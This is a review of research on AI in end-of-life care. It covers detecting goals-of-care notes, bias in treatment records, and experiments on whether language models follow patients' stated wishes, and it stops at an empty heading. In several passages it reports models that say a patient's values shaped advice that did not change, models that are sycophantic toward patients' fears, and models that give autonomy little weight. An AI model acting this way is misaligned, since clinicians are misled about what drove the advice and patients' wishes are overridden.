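Searching medical records for the words "goals of care" finds only 38.3% of the notes that contain a goals-of-care conversation (Kross 2023), since a clinician may simply write that the patient wants to be at home. Kross's team estimated that reviewing one month of notes for 2,500 patients by reading them all would take 3,000 hours and about $200,000.

Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, built a system to do most of this reading. Five people first read 4,642 notes and marked every goals-of-care conversation, which took 287 hours. They counted only discussions of the overall aims of care, so a code status by itself did not qualify. The team then trained BERT, a small language model from Google, on the marked notes. BERT can read at most 512 words or word fragments at a time, so a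 program split each note into passages, and BERT estimated the probability that each passage contained a goals-of-care conversation. The system gave each note the highest probability among its passages and flagged the note if that probability was above a threshold.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity (the share of real conversations that the system finds) but lowers precision (the share of flagged passages that contain real conversations). Lee and colleagues chose a low threshold, with an estimated sensitivity of 92.6% for patients, and planned to have people check the flagged passages, which made up 0.8% of the 2.64 million total.

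Newer language models can do this without the hand-marked training notes. In a 2025 follow-up, *Assessment of a zero-shot large language model*, Llama 3.3 worked from written instructions alone and matched the trained BERT, both with an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and precision) of 0.83. At Providence, a panel of experts labelled more than 500 notes, and *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Unger, 2026) reports results for ten set-ups of OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 had the best balance when it read each note whole.

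| System | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, high threshold (Lee and colleagues) | 70% | 84% |
| BERT, middle threshold | 80% | 67% |
| BERT, low threshold | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, notes in pieces (Unger) | 66% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1, whole notes | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, notes in pieces | 91% | 65% |

The two groups used different notes, so the table can't show whether GPT-4.1 is better than BERT. Precision depends on how common the conversations are, and Providence's figures imply that about 18% of its test notes contained one. If only 9% did, which is closer to what Lee's group found, and GPT-4.1's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 55% because there would be half as many real conversations to find. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

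Providence then ran its system live in four hospitals for six months. Each week the system found about 15 notes that the template method would have missed, and reviewers judged more than 80% of the notes it added to be good documentation. The review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026) counts only six studies on communication and documentation that reached clinical use.

All these systems detect that a conversation took place, but a treatment recommendation must be based on what the patient said, which is harder to extract. In *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information*, Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) used the language model Mistral 24.07 to extract the patient's priorities, code status, decision maker and completed forms from 100 notes at a Californian medical centre. They scored how close its answers were in meaning to those of nurses, with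 1 as a perfect match. The model did best on code status (0.81) and worst on the decision maker (0.61). Such scores can be too high, because "wants resuscitation" and "does not want resuscitation" share most of their words. A doctor who rated summaries of 20 of the notes, without knowing whether the model or a nurse had written each summary, gave the model an average of 3 out of 5 and the nurses 4.

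One of the notes in Unger's slides shows why it matters whose wish the software has found. A nurse had talked to the siblings of a woman who was on a ventilator and getting steadily worse. They believed that if she chose a do-not-resuscitate order, God would regard it as suicide. The excerpt does not record whether she believed this herself. A program that summarised the note as "religious objection to DNR" would have recorded her siblings' belief as her own preference.

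Software also has trouble distinguishing a "no" from missing information. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, gave an OpenAI model three differently worded prompts for the same 17 facts in American discharge summaries, including whether there was an order against resuscitation. The model could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented" for each fact. When two prompts produced different answers, 68.6% of the conflicts were between "no" and "not documented". For an order against resuscitation, "no" may mean that the patient discussed it and wants resuscitation, while "not documented" may mean that nobody asked. A database that merges the two will treat everyone who was never asked as someone who wants full treatment. Murin measured only whether the prompts agreed, so his figures do not show which answers were correct.

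### Why treatment given is a poor guide to treatment wanted

Developers may train models on the treatments patients received instead, because every record contains them. Auriemma and colleagues measured how often treatment and wishes differ. They first sorted patients' goals into comfort, function, longer life or unclear. They then divided the six months after each admission into periods, starting a new one at each documented goals-of-care conversation. Clinicians who had not seen the patients' goals sorted each period's care into the same categories by what it seemed intended to achieve.

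Care matched the goals in 50% of the 398 periods, conflicted with them in 19%, and could not be judged in 32%. Among the periods that could be judged, using the treatment as a label for the patient's wish would be wrong 27% of the time. Some of these conflicts may come from the categories, because mismatches were most common when the goal was to keep or regain function, and care that helps with function usually also prolongs life.

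A treatment's name may also reveal little about its purpose. Some of these patients had fluid drained from the abdomen to relieve pain, which suited their goal of comfort. Others had the same procedure so that doctors could find the cause of shock and keep them alive.

Much of the treatment in a medical record is there by default. The American study *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment* found that almost half of the patients had at least one treatment or code status that conflicted with the goal their surrogate had named. The most common conflict was a "full code" order, the default instruction to attempt resuscitation, for a patient whose surrogate wanted comfort care or something between comfort care and life-sustaining treatment. Ten patients received resuscitation although their surrogates had not chosen life-sustaining treatment as the goal.

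An invented example shows what a model would learn from such records. Suppose Ruth's hospital has treated 1,000 patients with her disease and prognosis, of whom 600 wanted comfort care and 400 wanted full treatment. The doctors asked half of each group what they wanted and followed their wishes. The rest got full treatment, the default. The records therefore show 300 patients with comfort care and 700 with full treatment.

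A model trained to predict treatment from clinical data would learn that a patient like Ruth has a 70% chance of receiving full treatment. If it recommends the more likely option, it will recommend full treatment. That would be right 70% of the time when tested on more records from the same hospital, but 40% of the time when tested against what the patients wanted. Training it on ten times as many records would not help, because they would show the same pattern of treatment.

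The model could also strengthen the habit. If doctors trusted its advice and asked only a quarter of patients about their wishes, the next 1,000 records would show 150 patients with comfort care and 850 with full treatment. A model retrained on those records would predict full treatment with more confidence, even though patients' wishes had not changed.

The error can also lead to too little treatment. If some patients went without dialysis because they lived too far from a clinic, a model would learn not to recommend dialysis for people like them. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, discuss a proven case of this type of error, in which commercial algorithms used past spending as a sign of medical need. For end-of-life care, the argument still relies mainly on reasoning like the dialysis example.

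Training only on patients whose goals are on record would let developers remove incorrect labels, but those patients are not typical. In Philadelphia, they were more often at very high risk of dying, and more often on medical than surgical services.

### When the recorded wish is itself misleading

Even a clear statement in the right field may not reflect what the patient values. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed a 2019–2020 survey of 1,469 people aged 58 or over in Switzerland. (This is not the Meier whose prototype gave advice on ethical dilemmas.) The survey asked how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside hospital. The true figure in Switzerland is below 8%, but only 9.3% of people chose the correct band, 0–25%. Overall, 65.2% said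 they would want resuscitation. Those who chose the correct band were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it, after adjustment for age, education, health and other differences.

A survey like this can't prove that the mistaken belief causes the preference, because people who want resuscitation may prefer to think it works. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which clinicians told patients the odds before asking whether they wanted resuscitation, and most declined. The wording of the survey question may also have led more people to choose resuscitation, since it did not mention comfort care as an alternative and some people may have thought that refusing meant being abandoned.

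A "yes" to resuscitation reflects both a person's treatment threshold, which depends on their values, and their estimate of the chance of survival. Someone might accept broken ribs and a risk of brain damage for a 60% chance of survival but not for an 8% chance. If the record contains only the "yes", a system can't tell whether the person would still say it after hearing the real figure, though a doctor could find out in a few minutes.

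Sometimes the order in the record was never what the patient wanted. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises a study of patients with do-not-resuscitate orders or similar forms. When researchers asked about life-sustaining treatment, 44% expressed wishes that differed from their code status. More than a third of those patients then had the do-not-resuscitate order revoked. A system that followed the record would have withheld treatment these patients wanted.

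Preferences also change. A 2014 systematic review led by Auriemma, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time. Even if 80% stayed the same, one in five would be out of date. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among healthier older people, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. A refusal that Ruth made in hospital last month is therefore more likely to reflect her current wishes than a form she signed at 65 when she was well.

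Some apparent changes occur when staff record a conditional wish in a field that has no room for conditions. One of the Philadelphia patients wanted to try a breathing tube for a limited time, so staff changed her code status to full code. A system reading that field would miss the time limit and treat her as wanting everything done.

### Standards for moving wishes between systems

A record of the patient's wishes also has to be available wherever the patient falls ill. *Unwanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation against patients' "Do Not Attempt Resuscitation" orders*, a review of Japanese research, describes 270 cases between 2014 and 2018 in which the patient was known to have such an order. The document was available at the time of cardiac arrest in only 15 of them (5.6%).

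American states use portable order forms, often called POLST (Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment). A clinician signs the form, and ambulance crews and other hospitals can follow it. *Demonstrating the impact of POLST forms on hospital care* looked at 1,507 patients who left Johns Hopkins Hospital between 2013 and 2015 with an active order against resuscitation or intubation. Staff had ordered a portable form for 69% of them. For the other 31%, the hospital had the order on record but had not arranged for a portable version to go home with the patient.

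Digital storage could make paper less important. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes American registries, platforms such as MyDirectives where people upload their own documents, and Electronic Palliative Care Coordination Systems, which let professionals in different institutions share a patient's preferences. Some record systems have templates for resuscitation orders and preferred place of death. But Ekbote and colleagues note that this information still has no universally adopted place or format, and that regional registries have trouble exchanging data.

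FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the main technical standard for sending data from one record system to another. A guide for advance directives applies it to a patient's goals, treatment preferences and the name of a chosen surrogate, and to copies of the signed document. The US government publishes a list of data that record systems should be able to exchange. It added treatment preferences to the list in 2023, the existence of an advance directive in 2024 and portable medical orders in 2025. But the federal rule for certified systems set an older version, without these items, as the minimum from January 2026.

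These formats work well for facts such as who the surrogate is, who wrote an entry and when. They can also store a sentence of free text, so a language model at the next hospital could read Alice's condition, "only if I live to see my granddaughter", in her transferred record. Software that reads only coded answers would miss it. Neither format records how strong her wish is, or what she believed about her chances when she chose, unless somebody asked her and wrote down the answer.

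## Experiments on whether language models act on stated preferences

Suppose a nurse asked Ruth what she wanted and wrote down that she would rather be at home than live a little longer. The note reached the right hospital, and it is now part of the input to a language model advising her doctor. To test whether her preference affects the model's recommendation, researchers can give the model the same case twice, change only what the patient wants, and compare the recommendations.

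In an early experiment, *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (2024), Nolan, Balch and colleagues relied on expert ratings instead. They invented 50 patients who could no longer decide for themselves and wrote five profiles of each patient's values, in formats ranging from numerical questionnaires to short narratives. A language model recommended treatment from each profile, and three experts rated the recommendations. The average ratings were 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values, with the highest scores for short free-text narratives. However, a good rating does not prove that the model used the profile. If most of the patients would have refused a ventilator, a model that always advised against one would also score well.

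### Basu's 104 trials

Basu made the direct comparison in February 2026, using two cases from notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

He then gave each case 13 endings. Twelve were statements by the patient, in six opposed pairs. In one pair, the patient said either that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or that they wanted to live as long as possible even if the side effects were severe. The other pairs concerned risk, cost, natural or conventional treatment, how complicated a treatment plan the patient could manage, and how much of the decision the patient wanted to make. The thirteenth ending, the control, was a statement that the patient had expressed no preferences. Four models answered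 every version once, for a total of 104 trials.

Each model gave a recommendation and scored it from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu calculated three measures from the scores:

- Default value orientation is the model's average score when the patient has stated no preference.
- Value sensitivity is the size of the change in score when the patient states a preference, divided by 4, the largest change possible on the scale.
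- Directional concordance is the share of preferences for which the score moved the way Basu had predicted. He made predictions for eight of the twelve. A patient who put quality of life first, for instance, should get less aggressive advice.

The last two columns below show each model's resulting advice for two patients with opposite wishes, calculated by adding the changes in Basu's appendix to the model's default.

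| Model | Default | Average sensitivity | Concordance | Score if quality of life comes first | Score if length of life comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.625 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The models always acknowledged the patient's values, as expected, since their instructions were to take preferences into account explicitly and the answer form had a field for whether they had done so. In another field, three of the four models always reported that the values had influenced the recommendation. One of these three, Gemini, gave the patient who put quality of life first the same score as the patient with no preference in both cases. Basu worries that a doctor who reads "the patient's values influenced this recommendation"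 will assume that the advice changed.

### How large the changes were

Basu writes that the scores moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, or 3% to 7% of the largest possible change. But his own formula divides the average change by 4, which gives 13% to 27%, matching the sensitivity figures in his results. The lower percentages look like the result of dividing by 4 twice.

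Even the corrected figures understate how responsive the models were. The averages include the four preferences for which Basu predicted no change in aggressiveness, such as wanting to hear all the options. Few of the scores could move by the full 4 points. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so their advice to someone like Ruth could become only one point more conservative, a sensitivity of 0.25. Gemini's default advice may already have suited her.

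Comparing the two opposite patients avoids this problem. All four models gave a 4 when the patient wanted to live as long as possible, though DeepSeek's score comes from only one case because its other answer was unusable. When the patient put quality of life first, the score was lower by 1.5 points for GPT-5.2, 2.0 for Gemini, 2.5 for Claude and 3.0 for DeepSeek. These differences are large on a scale where the widest possible gap is 4, and they count against the claim that models ignore wishes they have been told about. The claim is more accurate for preferences about cost, where the average change was less than half a point.

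Some predictions are also debatable. Basu expected more aggressive advice for a patient who said cost was not a concern, but such a patient might still want gentle treatment. GPT-5.2 gave this patient the same scores as the control. This lowered its concordance, even though the advice may have been right.

The main weakness is that the models scored their own recommendations. A model could raise its score from 2 to 4 while recommending much the same treatment, or change the treatment without changing the score. Two models might also use the scale differently, so GPT-5.2's score of 2.5 for the patient who put quality of life first does not necessarily reflect more aggressive treatment than Claude's 2.0 for a patient with no preference. Basu plans a larger version of the experiment with 20 to 30 cases, repeated answers and clinicians who judge the recommendations without knowing which model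 made them.

### Six attempts to fix the problem with prompts

Basu also tried six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the patient with chest discomfort.

| Change | Average sensitivity | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| List the patient's values and explain how each affected the decision | 0.146 | 0.500 |
| Score every treatment option against several criteria | 0.229 | 0.625 |
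| Explain afterwards what the advice would be for a patient with opposite values | 0.229 | 0.500 |
| Read examples of how values should change advice | 0.229 | 0.500 |
| Have a second prompt, written for an ethics auditor, review the advice | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Report its own default values before making a recommendation | 0.229 | 0.625 |

The rise in concordance from 0.500 to 0.625 means one more preference out of eight moved the score in the predicted direction. None of the six changes had a statistically significant effect, but the experiment was too small to detect one. Each change altered at most five of the 13 scores. With five altered scores, the test Basu used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five move the right way. His cut-off after correcting for six comparisons was 0.0083.

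The ethics auditor could not have helped, because Basu recorded its comments but never sent them back to the model. That trial still measures chance variation, because its first step repeated the original prompt exactly. Two of the 13 scores changed, even though the model ran at a setting meant to make its answers repeatable. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values also changed two scores, no more than rerunning the same prompt did.

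A more discouraging result is that concordance stayed at 0.500 even when the examples showed the model explicitly that patients who put quality of life first should get less aggressive care and those who put longevity first should get more. Basu suspects that prompts alone will not be enough and that developers may have to change how they train the models.

### How far the advice should move

Basu's measures don't specify how much a model should respond to a patient's preferences, so a researcher can't use them alone to tell whether a response is too small. A sensitivity of 0.27 might be too low for a decision about chemotherapy and too high for chest pain that could be a heart attack, where nearly everyone should have the same urgent tests.

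In simple cases, a model's treatment threshold, the probability of illness above which it recommends treatment, shows how heavily it weighs an untreated illness against unnecessary treatment. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same theory in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* to test GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They first asked a model for the probability that each patient was ill. In a separate conversation, they asked it to label the patient ill or not ill, or to defer the decision. From many such pairs of answers, they calculated how heavily the model must weigh a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral for its decisions to make sense. They then told the model how heavily to weigh each outcome and repeated the calculation.

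Nadia's case shows how this gives a target. If we ignore deferral, a model that recommends surgery whenever it puts the probability of cancer above 0.3 implies that a missed cancer is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless operation (0.7 / 0.3). Nadia says that for her it is nine times as bad, so the cut-off should fall to 0.10. If it falls only to 0.2, the implied ratio rises to 4. That is a move in the right direction, which would earn a perfect score on Basu's concordance measure, but the ratio has moved less than halfway to nine.

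Yamin and colleagues found that every model they tested had trouble adopting the costs it was given. The costs the models said they would use also differed from those their decisions implied. This mismatch is a reason to distrust both Basu's self-assigned scores and his remedy of asking a model to report its own defaults. The costs in Yamin's experiment were explicit instructions, whereas a real patient is more likely to say "I couldn't bear another operation", and a model would have to judge what that implies before acting on it.

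Models also fail to act on changes that have nothing to do with values. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) presents expert-checked pairs of questions about drug safety in which one fact about the patient changes, so that a safety rule either starts or stops applying. Models often kept their original judgement of the risk after the fact that justified it had changed, even when their explanations mentioned the change. General models averaged 45.5% on these questions and specialised medical models 38.3%. Mentioning a patient's wish without acting on it may therefore be part of a wider problem in how models use new information, and training on more medical text does not seem to fix it.

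### Labels for a model's values

Basu aimed to supply data for the "Values In the Model" labels, which came out of RAISE (Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare), a September 2025 symposium in Portland, Maine. Harvard Medical School co-hosted it, and according to the school's Center for Bioethics, the symposium's supporters included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* names Isaac Kohane, Yu's co-author, as the leader of the resulting paper.

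The developer would supply part of a value label, for example by declaring whether the system had been trained to recommend more procedures for a hospital that charges for each one. The rest would come from test cases. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a case in which a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 53% of clinicians put preventing imminent harm first and 47% put her autonomy first. Fourteen language models were also split, and some of their answers mentioned legal liability. A hospital that chose one of these models would also be choosing its answer to this question, and at present would probably not know what that answer was.

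Basu's results suggest that a label would need a separate score for each specialty, because GPT-5.2's default was 4 for the patient with chest discomfort and 3 for the patient with cancer. Labeling Gemini "conservative" would mislead a patient who had asked to live as long as possible, because Gemini gave that patient a 4. For anyone who has stated a wish, how the model responds to wishes is more useful than its default recommendation. The labels would also need regular updates, because developers release new versions and published test cases tend to end up in the training data.

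### Working out a model's priorities from its choices

In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), who again include Kohane, looked only at which of two options a model picks, not at scores it assigns itself. The team used a language model to draft 50 dilemmas. One physician edited or rejected each draft, and a second then independently approved or rejected it. Every case states what the patient or surrogate wants, so missing information cannot explain why a model overrides that wish.

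Each option has a hidden label for each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (being fair to others). The label is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Both options in a case must come at some ethical cost. The team then looked for the four weights that best explained a model's choices, using this formula:

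log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four principles of weight × (label of option 1 − label of option 2)

Ruth's case could be one of the dilemmas. Chemotherapy might score +1 for beneficence, because it could lengthen her life, and −1 for autonomy. Going home would score the reverse. Subtracting the scores for going home from those for chemotherapy gives +2 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. A decision-maker with a weight of 0.5 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy has log-odds of 1 − 2 = −1, and so would choose chemotherapy about 27% of the time. If the weight for autonomy were only 0.25, the log-odds would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability would be about 62%. Estimating the weights takes more than one case, but 50 cases with different conflicts are enough. The final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

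Twenty physicians answered all the cases for the first version of the study, and their median level of disagreement was equivalent to a split of about 70 to 30. The 12 models answered each case ten times, at a setting that allows answers to vary. Eleven of them gave the same answer all ten times on at least half the cases. The models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. The instruction to choose an option did not cause this consistency, since about 99% of answers still recommended one of the options after the team removed that instruction.

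Most models had priorities within the range found among the physicians. In the revised version of the paper, the four exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Autonomy's share was 6.1% to 12.8% for these models, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, paid for part of the research.

The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on how the cases were labelled. When physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians, but only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four principles. The physicians' 43.7% is not a correct answer either, because most of them came from American academic hospitals and nobody asked patients how much weight their own wishes should have.

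The team also tested whether changing the values described in a case would change the decision. They rewrote the sentences about values in each case and tested three models. Rewording the sentences without changing their meaning altered fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the team simply asked again. Reversing their meaning altered 23%. So the models did respond to the meaning, though about three-quarters of their decisions stayed the same. Some of those should have stayed the same, because one reversed value need not outweigh everything else in a case, but the experiment does not show how many.

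As in Basu's trials, the models were good at discussing values. Their explanations covered on average 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. In most cases a model would make the same decision however often it was asked, but a doctor who read its case for Ruth going home alongside its case for chemotherapy could easily think the decision might have gone either way.

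### One consistent model and many different doctors

If 1,000 patients face a dilemma that splits doctors 70 to 30, and each sees a different doctor, about 700 will hear one recommendation and 300 the other. A patient who dislikes the advice can ask another doctor and has a fair chance of hearing something different. If all 1,000 consult the same model, they will probably all hear the same recommendation, and asking again will not help. Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture".

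Variety among doctors keeps one person's priorities from deciding every case, but it is a crude safeguard. A patient's treatment depends on which doctor she happens to see, and Ruth may well get one who favours chemotherapy. A model that chose recommendations at random, in the same proportions as the doctors, would reproduce their spread of opinion and serve Ruth no better. Consistency would be good if the model always sent Ruth home and always offered Alice chemotherapy, provided the treatment could keep Alice alive until the birth. It becomes a problem when the model gives the same advice to patients who want different things.

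Different models could provide some of this variety. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference in how much priorities varied among the models and among the physicians. But a hospital usually installs one system. Running several and showing the doctor where they disagree would cost more and take longer, and somebody would have to choose the models and decide how to handle disagreements.

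How much the models differ is also uncertain. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, and all 11 put justice first. They chose the option labelled as just in 57% to 70% of the cases that had one, and most often this meant dividing resources equally, regardless of who was sickest. The models showed almost no difference in which values they favoured. The two studies used different models and cases, and about 60% of the rare-disease cases went before a committee, where questions of fairness naturally come up. Zhao's team also allowed only a one-letter answer, while the models in the other study wrote out their reasoning.

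Who made the decision mattered much more. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected autonomy were 5.71 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues see this as deference to authority. But they compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within the same case. Conflicts involving justice were concentrated in the committee cases, so the models may have chosen autonomy less often there partly because the alternative was justice, the value that models favour most. If the effect is real, a doctor could get different advice for Ruth by writing "the ethics committee must decide" instead of "the patient must decide".

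### When a patient's fear changes the advice

A model can also change its advice too easily. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 67 real patients at an Australian hospital who had unruptured brain aneurysms. An aneurysm is a weak, bulging spot in an artery that may never burst but can kill if it does. Doctors can monitor it, fill it with fine metal coils threaded through a blood vessel, or open the skull and clip it. The hospital's specialist team had recommended monitoring in 49 cases, coils in 10 and a clip in 8.

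Each case had four versions: a doctor's description, the same information in the patient's voice, and two copies of the patient's version with an added sentence expressing fear either of treatment or of leaving the aneurysm alone. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered every version five times, for 4,020 answers in all, and the majority answer from each set of five counted.

Fear of treatment had its clearest effect on Claude, which switched from recommending treatment to giving no definite recommendation in ten cases and never did the reverse. Adding either fear moved the models' advice away from the specialist team's choice 18 times and towards it 10 times. Narayan and colleagues regard this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear.

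The threshold formula offers another way to judge these changes. Dread of an operation is part of the harm it does, so it raises H and with it the probability of rupture at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A patient close to the threshold should then be advised to watch and wait, even if the specialists would treat someone calmer. The team's decision is a poor standard here, because the researchers added the fear after the team had decided. Switching a patient who is terrified of open surgery from a clip to coils would count as a move away from the experts, although it may be the better choice for that patient.

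By this standard, the models mostly failed to respond to fear of treatment. If they had been adapting to the patient, or saying what the patient hoped to hear, they should have changed more recommendations from treatment to watching. Claude never did. ChatGPT did in four cases, but in five others it changed from watching to treatment, the opposite of what a patient afraid of treatment would want. ChatGPT's responses to fear of rupture matched the patient's fear a little better, changing from watching to treatment in three cases and never the reverse. These numbers are so small that the changes could be mostly chance.

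Changing from the doctor's description to the patient's neutral account had clearer effects, which are harder to defend because the change added no preference or medical information. Gemini withdrew its recommendation to treat in seven cases and never added one. In cases where the models still recommended treatment, Gemini switched from clip to coils in six and ChatGPT in seven, and neither switched the other way. The benefits and harms were the same in both versions, so when a model's answer changed, at least one of its two answers must be wrong for that patient. Gemini's errors may have been in its answers to the doctor's description, since it recommended treatment significantly more often than the specialists did there, but not when the patient was speaking.

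A statement of fear is also less informative than a preference. Someone who says "I'm scared of the operation" has not said that they would rather live with the risk of a burst artery. They may think the operation is far more dangerous than it is, in which case the right response is to tell them the real figures, as with the Swiss survey respondents who overestimated how often resuscitation works. Narayan and colleagues call Claude's lack of a firm answer "clinically sterile", which is fair if the conversation ends there. Not giving a firm answer would be good practice if the model then asked what the patient was afraid of, but the experiment allowed only one exchange.

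Gemini's tone could make its advice harder to question. It opened 85% of its answers with sympathy when patients feared a rupture, compared with 40% when they feared treatment. These answers also used the most confident language in the study. Patients may read the sympathy and confidence as a sign that the advice accounts for their feelings, but fear of rupture barely changed what Gemini recommended.

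Even a clear preference does not always settle what an AI system should recommend. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical cancer patient who has run out of standard treatments and wants aggressive care whatever the prognosis. In one version, the AI system considers the request but recommends palliative care, because a third round of drugs would probably add very little life and do considerable harm. In another, it follows the request, and the patient dies after severe side effects. The paper treats the first outcome as a failure to respect autonomy and the second as a failure to protect the patient.

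Whether the second outcome was a mistake depends on what the patient knew. If the patient understood that the drugs would probably add very little and still wanted to try, a bad result does not show that the choice was wrong. If the patient expected a cure, the system followed a wish that a short conversation might have changed.

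## Cross-cultural studies of who decides, who is told and what counts as a good death

Most of the experiments on language models assumed a patient who knows the prognosis, makes the decision and is willing to talk about dying. In many families at least one of these assumptions is false. A doctor may tell a woman's son how long she has left and say nothing to her, the son may choose her treatment, and she and her son may never mention death to each other. If that is how she wants it, a system that explains her survival odds and asks what she would like to do goes against her wishes, even if it then recommends the right treatment.

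### Who hears the prognosis

People may want to know their diagnosis but not their prognosis. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* reports the views of patients and relatives, health professionals and members of the public in Saudi Arabia on disclosing each. Overall, 90.5% of participants supported plain disclosure of the diagnosis, as did 99.3% of the health professionals. But only 36.3% of patients, 25.3% of the public and 6.7% of clinicians supported disclosing a bad prognosis. An AI system that copied the clinicians would withhold the prognosis from many patients who want to know it.

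Relatives often hear more about the prognosis than the patient does. Of the 373 nurses in *Ethical Dilemmas Among Oncology Nurses in China*, 43.7% reported full disclosure to families and 20.1% to patients, while 11% avoided the subject with both.

Practice also varies between neighbouring countries. According to earlier research cited in *When should Home-visit nurses initiate end-of-life discussions for patients with Organ failure*, 67% of hospice cancer patients in Taiwan are told that they have only days to live, compared with 20% in South Korea and 5% in Japan. A single rule for "East Asian patients" would therefore not fit practice in all three countries.

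These figures describe what staff do, which may not be what patients want. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, a survey of about 300 patients and their physicians, 98.1% of the patients wanted to know even if their illness was terminal. Yet 14.7% of the physicians thought terminally ill patients would want only their families to know, or would not want to know at all.

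Doctors don't always tell American patients their prognosis either. The review *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* cites a study of 590 Americans with metastatic cancer, 71% of whom wanted to know their life expectancy. Only 17.6% remembered a doctor telling them, so at least half of the group wanted an estimate but didn't remember receiving one. The other 29% did not say they wanted one, although people often describe the United States as valuing openness. The review also reports that, on average, Asian patients are less keen than Western patients to discuss life expectancy and keener to have relatives present for bad news.

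### Who makes the decision

Patients in Asia mostly want a part in decisions about their own care. In the seven surveys on this question found by the systematic review *Asian patients' perspectives on advance care planning*, between 51% and 95% of patients saw themselves as the main decision maker, alone or with relatives or doctors, and 5% to 31% preferred to leave the decision to family or physician. The first range doesn't separate patients who wanted to decide alone from those who wanted to decide with others, so we can't tell how many wanted the individual control that Western consent forms assume.

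*Desire for Information and Preference for Participation in Treatment Decisions*, an Indian survey of 133 cancer patients at one hospital, found that about 66% wanted to share the decision with their family, 21% wanted to make it themselves and 13% wanted the family to make it. Demographic variables and diagnosis had no significant association with the wish to involve family, so an AI system could not have inferred a patient's preference from those details.

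The Asian review's figures on willingness to write an advance directive vary just as widely:

| Place | Nursing home residents | Cancer patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 88% | 34% |
| China | 32% | 80% |
| South Korea | 59% | 52–74% |

In Hong Kong, the nursing home residents surveyed were far more willing to write advance directives than the cancer patients, and in China the reverse was true. The surveys differed in wording and setting, which may explain some of this variation. Even so, the variation makes "Chinese patients are reluctant to write directives" a poor generalization for a model to learn.

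Signed forms may not show who patients wanted to make the decision. *Advance Care Planning for Older People with Cancer* cites a Taiwanese study in which relatives had signed 82.1% of do-not-resuscitate forms and patients 17.9%. Some of the patients whose relatives signed had probably wanted their family to decide, but others may have been too ill to sign by the time anyone raised the subject. A model trained on the forms would learn that Taiwanese families decide, but not how many patients had agreed to that.

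Western countries also differ among themselves. *Navigating end-of-life decision-making on ECLS discontinuation in children* asked clinicians what they would do when a machine that replaces a child's heart or lung function was no longer achieving its purpose. In northern Europe, 68% chose to stop life support and give comfort care, as did 62% in western Europe. In southern Europe, 34% preferred to keep the machine running without adding further treatment, as did 50% in eastern Europe. The southern and eastern percentages are rough because each group had fewer than 30 respondents.

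### Talking about death and where to die

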